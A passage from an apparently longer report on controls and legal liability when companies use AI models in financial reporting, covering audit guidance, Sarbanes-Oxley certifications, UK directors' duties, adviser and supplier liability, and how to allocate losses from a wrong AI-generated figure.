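Rules written specifically for AI are still scarce. CalCPA, the Californian accountants' society, notes that the PCAOB's recent changes on technology-assisted analysis don't cover AI specifically, and that no formal safe harbour protects audit firms that use it. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, said firms needed clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use. The PCAOB has since asked for comments on its priorities, and board member George Botic invited views on updating audit standards for AI, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB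 Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*.

In Britain, the FRC (2026) has published guidance on generative and agentic AI, but it concerns the tools that auditors use in their own work. The law firm RPC stresses in *The risks and rewards of AI* that the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the quality of the audit.

For now, companies learn most about what their auditors want from the audit firms themselves. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* starts with an inventory of where the company uses AI, what data each tool relies on and how people review the output, then covers access, version control and testing before deployment. Deloitte wants a log of model versions, prompts, key inputs and outputs, and approvals. KPMG adds that a company that fixes a fault in an AI tool should ask whether the fault was also a deficiency in its controls.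 The manufacturer should ask this about the steel supplier's terms, which had gone unconfirmed for six months.

Deloitte also advises managers to agree early with their auditors on what will count as sufficient evidence. Judging by the FRC's figures, only about a fifth of the companies using these tools have discussed them with external auditors. A company that waits until the year-end audit may find that it never saved the prompts, which it can't recreate.

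### Do the controls reduce errors?

Emett and colleagues reason from the principles of the 2013 framework and illustrate them with short cases. In each case, the company finds a problem and adds a control. The cases are plausible, but they don't report how many errors the new control caught, or compare error rates with and without the controls. The audit and consulting firms that recommend the guidance also earn fees from helping companies with their controls.

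Of these controls, fixed accounting rules have the best record in tests of individual methods. Panda's rules caught about half of the planted errors without a false alarm. Requiring citations is a weaker control than it sounds unless a person or a program opens the source, as the wrong citations in FinBalance showed.

The guidance also calls for a "validated" confidence threshold for automatic posting. The unanimous wrong answers in Wang's tests are a good reason to validate the threshold rather than trust the model's own confidence.

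The guidance lists comparing several models among its methods. A framework from FEI (2026), an association of finance executives that sponsors COSO, includes it with three others: human review, tests on data with known answers, and monitoring for anomalies. The models can make the same mistake, as the agents in MBABench-2.0 did, and two models given the old steel terms will both produce £150,000.

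A company can test whether these controls help its own reviewers. It could plant the same errors in copies of 20 old forecasts, then have reviewers check half of them with source links, an exception log and a checklist, and half without these aids. Each reviewer would get some of each, so that one very good reviewer doesn't skew the result. Twenty forecasts are enough to detect only a large difference, but a control that takes several hours a month ought to make one.

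### What a small team can afford

The guidance recommends that companies suit their governance to their size and keep enough documentation to trace a decision without losing the time that the tool saves. However, its sample committee has members from legal, compliance, IT, risk management and business operations, and many small companies have none of the first four departments. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework by accounting leaders from Fortune 100 and other large public companies. It costs $195, far less than the staff time needed to apply it.

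In the FRC's survey, 67% of FTSE 100 respondents reported central review or licensing of generative AI, compared with 41% of other respondents. Most of the others also work for large companies, so the share among small companies may be even lower.

As a rough calculation, suppose the manufacturer's controls take 20 hours to set up and three hours a month to run, at £50 an hour. They cost £2,800 in the first year and £1,800 a year after that. Leasing a machine for one unnecessary month would cost £9,000, so the controls save more than they cost if they prevent one such mistake every three years. Applying the same controls to 20 minor uses, such as drafting emails to suppliers, would cost £56,000 in the first year and prevent very little loss.

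A small team should therefore keep the full set of controls for the one or two outputs that could lead to an expensive decision. Everything else probably needs only an approved tool, a ban on uploading confidential data to public tools, and the automatic tie-outs.

Duties are harder to separate in a small finance team, but two people are enough. If the accountant sets up the forecast, the CFO can review it, provided the CFO can't change the settings without the accountant knowing. A company with only one finance employee could ask its outside accountant to check the prompt, settings and exception log every quarter, and a director could question the forecast before each large payment.

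## Who is answerable when the figure is wrong?

The people who approve and certify a company's accounts are answerable for the figures in them, even if a language model produced them. The main American and British provisions on company accounts contain no exception for errors made by software. But a person's liability for an error depends largely on what they knew and what checks they had arranged. An executive who honestly relied on a wrong figure has usually committed no crime, but may still have failed to set up adequate controls.

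### One wrong figure

Suppose a listed company uses a model to estimate what it owes suppliers for work they have done but not yet billed. The model uses prices from an expired contract and gives an estimate of £2.0 million. The correct amount is £3.2 million, so the accounts overstate profit by £1.2 million. Months later, the corrected accounts show that the company had broken a condition of its bank loan, and the bank charges it £400,000.

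| Who | Part in the error | What their responsibility mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Put the estimate in the ledger | Whether they followed the company's procedures |
| Reviewer | Approved it without opening the current contract | What the review was supposed to cover |
| CFO | Presented the accounts to the board | What the CFO knew, and whether the controls were adequate |
| Board | Approved the accounts | Whether the directors had good reason to believe them |
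| Auditor | Gave a clean opinion | Whether the audit met professional standards |
| Outside adviser | Designed the method of estimation | Whether a competent adviser would have tested it |
| Software supplier | Provided the tool | What the contract promises |

The preparer and the reviewer answer mainly to their employer. The law on company accounts concentrates on the people above them.

### What American officers certify

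Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and CFO of an American listed company certify each quarterly and annual report. Section 302, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, uses different wording for the figures and for the controls behind them.

When officers certify the figures, they confirm that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. A CFO who believed the £2.0 million figure was correct could truthfully sign this part of the certification.

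The part about controls has no such qualification. The officers certify that they are responsible for internal controls, designed those controls so that material information reaches the officers, and evaluated them within the 90 days before the report. If nobody had to compare the model's prices with current contracts, this part of the certificate may be wrong even if the CFO had never heard of the expired contract. Reliance on software doesn't explain why the company had no check that would have found the error, though it can explain why an officer didn't know about it.

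An officer who has never tested an important review, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss, has little basis for certifying that the controls work. A CFO might still prefer not to run the test, because a bad result would be awkward to have on file. If the test reveals a significant deficiency, the officers have to disclose it to the auditors and to the board's audit committee.

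The officers must also report significant changes in controls that occur after their evaluation. If a supplier replaces the model behind a tool two weeks after the evaluation, the company has to decide whether that is a significant change. It may well be if the tool checks a material figure, but it probably isn't if the tool only drafts commentary.

Section 404 also requires management to assess and report each year on the company's controls over financial reporting as of the end of the financial year. The U.S. Code requires the company's auditor to give its own opinion on that assessment, but exempts companies below a certain size and recently listed "emerging growth" companies. At an exempt company, the auditor still audits the accounts, but no outsider has to test the controls over an AI tool for this purpose.

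### Penalties for officers

Criminal liability comes from a separate certificate under section 906. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years. Both offences require knowledge, so an honest mistake isn't a crime under this section, whether a person or a model made it. An officer who knew that the £2.0 million came from an expired contract and signed anyway could not use the model as an excuse.

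Officers can also lose money without a criminal case. If misconduct leads to a material breach of the reporting rules and the company has to restate its accounts, section 304 makes the chief executive and CFO repay bonuses and share-based pay from the 12 months after the faulty accounts first appeared. They must also repay profits from selling the company's shares in that period. A CFO who had received a $300,000 bonus and made $500,000 from selling shares in that period would owe $800,000.

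A model error that involved no misconduct would not trigger this section, though other rules on recovering pay might apply. A reviewer who faked a record of checking the figure could trigger it, and the section doesn't specify that the misconduct must be the CFO's own.

Two other sections matter for text that a model drafts. Section 303 makes it unlawful for an officer, or anyone acting under an officer's direction, to fraudulently mislead an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Asking a model for a convincing explanation of a number the CFO knows is unsupported, then giving that explanation to the auditor, could violate this section. Section 401 covers adjusted figures, such as profit before one-off costs, in press releases as well as elsewhere. These figures must not contain an untrue statement of a material fact, and the company must reconcile them with the figures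 under standard accounting rules. An earnings announcement therefore needs the same tie-out as the accounts.

### What British directors approve

In the UK, the whole board approves the annual accounts, and one director signs the balance sheet. Under section 393 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must not approve accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances. The auditor must take that duty into account, but it remains with the directors.

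A director commits an offence under section 414 of the *Companies Act 2006* if they knew the accounts didn't comply with the act, or were reckless about whether they did, and also failed to take reasonable steps to put the accounts right or prevent their approval. The penalty is a fine. A director who noticed the £2.0 million, asked for the current contract and tried to stop the vote would have a good defence.

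Recklessness is the more likely problem with AI tools. A director is more likely to be found reckless if they had read a report of repeated errors in the tool's estimates and voted for the accounts without asking whether anyone had corrected them than if they had no idea anything was wrong.

Directors must also exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence under section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006*. The standard is that of a reasonably diligent person with both the knowledge expected of someone in that role and the knowledge this director actually has. According to the official notes on *Section 174*, courts used to judge directors only by the knowledge they actually had, which favoured those who knew little.

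So a finance director can't plead ignorance of how unbilled costs work. A non-executive director from a marketing background needs less accounting knowledge, but still has to meet the standard for a non-executive. If that director used to build language models and knows that they may invent numbers to fill gaps, the law expects them to use that knowledge.

Directors owe the section 174 duty of care to the company, so the company, rather than the bank that lent to it, would normally bring a claim for breach. The duty covers more than published accounts. A director who carelessly relies on a cash forecast in a board paper could breach it, even though sections 393 and 414 don't cover the forecast.

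WilmerHale's *AI and Directors' Duties* (2026) concludes that AI neither creates new duties for directors nor changes existing ones. The law firm says directors don't need technical expertise, but they do need a working understanding of the company's important AI tools and their risks. Directors who accept AI outputs uncritically, including when they use a chatbot to prepare for a board meeting, may face doubts about whether they used reasonable care and independent judgment.

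### Can a board rely on a model as it relies on an adviser?

ICAEW's *General duties owed to the company* explains that directors may take advice but must use their own judgment in deciding whether to follow it. They may also delegate work, but an article on Mondaq points out that they must still supervise it. The article cites *Re Westmid Packing Services*, in which the court held that each director must stay informed about the company's affairs and join in supervising them. The article argues that a director who fails to question or verify flawed AI analysis could face a claim under section 174 if the company loses money.

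The same article compares relying on AI with relying on professional advice. The comparison is useful but favours the model too much. An accountant has qualifications that a board can check, owes the company a duty of care and usually carries insurance. A model has none of these, and it can describe a calculation that it never performed. A board therefore has no reason to spend less time questioning a model's estimate than it would spend on an accountant's.

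Under the business judgment rule, American courts usually won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on an informed basis, even if it turned out badly. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that this deference is justified only if AI tools support human judgment and don't replace it. Otherwise, they write, the rule risks protecting "abdication" instead of discretion.

In the earlier case of the manufacturer's machine, a board that followed the model's advice to wait without asking about a lease or the steel supplier's terms would, on this view, have a much weaker claim to deference than one that asked about both and still chose badly. This is an argument about how courts ought to apply the rule, and directors can't assume that courts will apply it this way. They still have a reason to record their questions in the minutes, because an entry that reads only "the board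 considered the AI forecast" wouldn't show what they asked.

### The British declaration on controls

Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code now asks boards to declare whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date. It resembles the American report on controls, but it covers more and has less legal force:

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | UK Code, Provision 29 |
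|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Management | The board |
| Controls covered | Financial reporting | All material controls, including operational and compliance ones |
| Date of the assessment | End of the financial year | Balance sheet date |
| Outside check | Auditor's opinion, with exemptions | Optional |
| Legal force | Law, enforced by the SEC | Comply, or explain why not |

The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) works on a "comply or explain" basis, so a board may depart from a provision if it gives its reasons. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, the first declarations under Provision 29 will appear in 2027, and most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50 material controls. Because the provision extends beyond financial reporting, a board could include its controls over an AI cash forecast among its material controls, even if the forecast never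 appears in the accounts.

Outsiders will learn little about any particular tool from the declaration. The FRC doesn't expect companies to list their material controls or describe how they tested them, and expects most reports to be no longer than two pages. A shareholder who reads that all material controls were effective can't tell whether the board counted the check on unbilled costs among them.

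The declaration is best read as the board's opinion on one date, based on what it knew then. If the company finds in June that its tool uses expired prices and fixes the fault by its December year-end, it doesn't have to report the failure unless the problem had become public. If the fault is discovered only after the annual report is published, and the accounts need restating, the company doesn't have to revise the declaration.

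Even so, it goes beyond what many companies used to disclose. In a sample of 100 companies that the FRC reviewed in 2023, 84 said they had reviewed the effectiveness of their controls and 69 reported whether the controls were effective. Only 27 reported on all their material controls.

### When an outside adviser used the model

Suppose now that an accounting firm prepared the £2.0 million estimate with its own AI tool. The most relevant English analysis is a legal statement published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group. The statement covers accidental harm under the private law of England and Wales, not regulation or deliberate fraud by users. It is not binding, but Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the group's earlier statement on cryptoassets.

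The UKJT's main conclusion is that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most AI errors. According to SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), using AI does not remove a professional's own responsibility. A firm that passed on the estimate without checking it could therefore be negligent, just as it could if a trainee had taken the prices from the wrong contract.

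Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that a professional may also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have. This would be hard to prove for most accounting judgments now, because the best models still make many errors on difficult month-end tasks. Negligence is easier to imagine in a task such as searching 5,000 contracts for changed prices, where a firm without software might read only a sample.

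A business also can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a chatbot supplied the false information. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that a company can be liable for a misstatement if it adopts what the chatbot wrote. A treasurer who pastes the £2.0 million figure into a letter to the bank has made it the company's statement. The model isn't a legal person, so the company isn't liable for it as an employer is for an employee. But the company can be liable for a person who used the tool negligently, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains.

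A claimant must still show that the error caused the loss, and in this example that isn't obvious. The company did owe £3.2 million, so it might have broken the loan condition even with correct accounts. To recover the £400,000, it would normally have to show that it would have avoided the charge if it had known the right figure in time, for example by postponing some spending or asking the bank for a waiver.

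Sometimes several faults combine and nobody can show that any one of them caused the harm. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the UKJT sees no reason why courts couldn't then use the more flexible tests of causation they already apply in other kinds of case.

The adviser could also argue that the company was partly at fault. Mills & Reeve note that this partial defence should remain available, and that non-commercial users are less likely to have been negligent. A finance department is a commercial user, so it can't rely on that second point. If a court found the company 25% responsible because its own reviewer never opened the contract, the adviser would pay £300,000 of the £400,000.

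Advising clients can also create duties to a regulator, which preparing a forecast for the company's own board generally doesn't. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the British authorities are still working out how existing financial regulation should apply as firms move from AI that assists decisions to AI that acts under human oversight. A finance team should therefore get legal advice before it starts offering its tool's recommendations to clients, because approval for internal use doesn't mean the tool meets the rules for advising them.

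### The software supplier

A claim against the company that trained the underlying model is the least likely to succeed. The UKJT thinks developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A developer can't easily foresee, for example, that a particular customer will leave an expired contract in the folder the model reads.

Claimants probably can't avoid having to prove negligence by treating the model as a defective product. Britain's no-fault regime under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies only to tangible products, and Mills & Reeve report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) thinks it is unlikely to cover most professional AI tools.

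A firm that builds accounting software on someone else's model is in a different position, because its software updates could support the argument that it had assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman call this one of the statement's more surprising findings. If the firm replaced the model overnight and the new one ignored contract dates, the firm would find it harder to argue that the resulting error was unforeseeable.

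The contract will usually matter most. The finance team should look for any promise of accuracy, any clause that makes the customer responsible for checking outputs, and any cap on what the supplier will pay. For example, if the supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees of £30,000, the company would bear at least £370,000 of the £400,000 loss even if it won its case.

The company would also need evidence of what went wrong. COSO's guidance recommends saving prompts, model versions and source files, and these would show whether the tool misread the current contract or the company supplied only the old one. The supplier has a good defence if the company supplied only the old contract.

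### Bank guidance leaves out generative AI

Banks have more experience than most companies in deciding who is responsible for a model, because their regulators have published guidance on statistical models since 2011. American regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly.

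The guidance can cover only part of a report. It applies to a bank's statistical forecast of loan losses, but not to a language model that explains the forecast to the board, or to simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The bank can still apply the general approach to the language model, including independent validation, monitoring of results and clear roles, but the guidance contains no tests designed for a model that writes text.

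The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance isn't enforceable. The OCC, one of the three agencies behind it, states that examiners won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask banks how they use AI, including generative and agentic AI. A listed bank's officers still have to certify its accounts, as the officers of any listed company do.

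An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers now have to work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves. It also cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth rate means little without the number of cases in 2021, when few companies used such tools, and it covers all kinds of disputes, not just those over wrong figures. The warning about insurance is more useful, because a CFO can ask the company's insurer in writing whether its policies cover a loss from an AI error.

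### Who should bear the loss?

The law leaves companies some freedom in how they divide responsibility. They could make the CFO solely responsible for AI-generated figures, try to share the cost of errors with suppliers, or pay an independent firm to test the tools. The argument for each option is based on the incentives it creates, since none of the legal sources here measures whether it reduces errors.

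Making the CFO responsible makes it clear who must answer for a wrong figure, and gives that person a strong reason to make sure somebody has checked the estimate. But the CFO can't be solely responsible in law, because in America the chief executive also certifies the accounts and in Britain the whole board approves them. Finance leaders are also under pressure to adopt AI, so holding a CFO responsible for a tool's figures would be unfair, and probably ineffective, unless the CFO could refuse the tool, delay it or switch it off.

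Making suppliers liable for errors puts some of the cost on the firm best able to fix the software, but it can't replace the company's own checks, because many errors start with the company's data or instructions. It may also be worth little financially. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a £400,000 loss, and the supplier would be at fault in a quarter of cases. Unlimited liability would be worth an average of £1,000 a year to the company, before legal costs, and a cap of £30,000 would reduce that to £75. A company that a £400,000 loss could bankrupt might reasonably pay more than £1,000 a year for the protection, but insurance might be a better way to get it.

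Most companies would probably gain more by negotiating for information. WilmerHale recommends contract terms on security, access rights, notice of incidents and changes to the system. Two weeks' notice of a new model would let the team retest the estimate of unbilled costs before the next close and perhaps prevent the loss instead of sharing it.

Independent assurance can find a weak control before it causes a loss, and the people who test the controls have no stake in the project. But an auditor's opinion on controls doesn't guarantee each figure, and a test in October may not apply to the model that the supplier installs in November. Outside assurance could even make the company's own reviewers less careful. The directors remain responsible for the accounts whatever the outside firm concludes.

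For most companies, it is probably best to make the CFO responsible, with real power to refuse a tool, and to use supplier contracts mainly to get notice and records. Outside assurance is worth its cost for the few tools that feed material figures into published accounts. The FRC's guidance allows a board to buy assurance for just one part of its controls, so the company in the example could have an outside firm test the estimate of unbilled costs and have its own staff check the tool that drafts its commentary.
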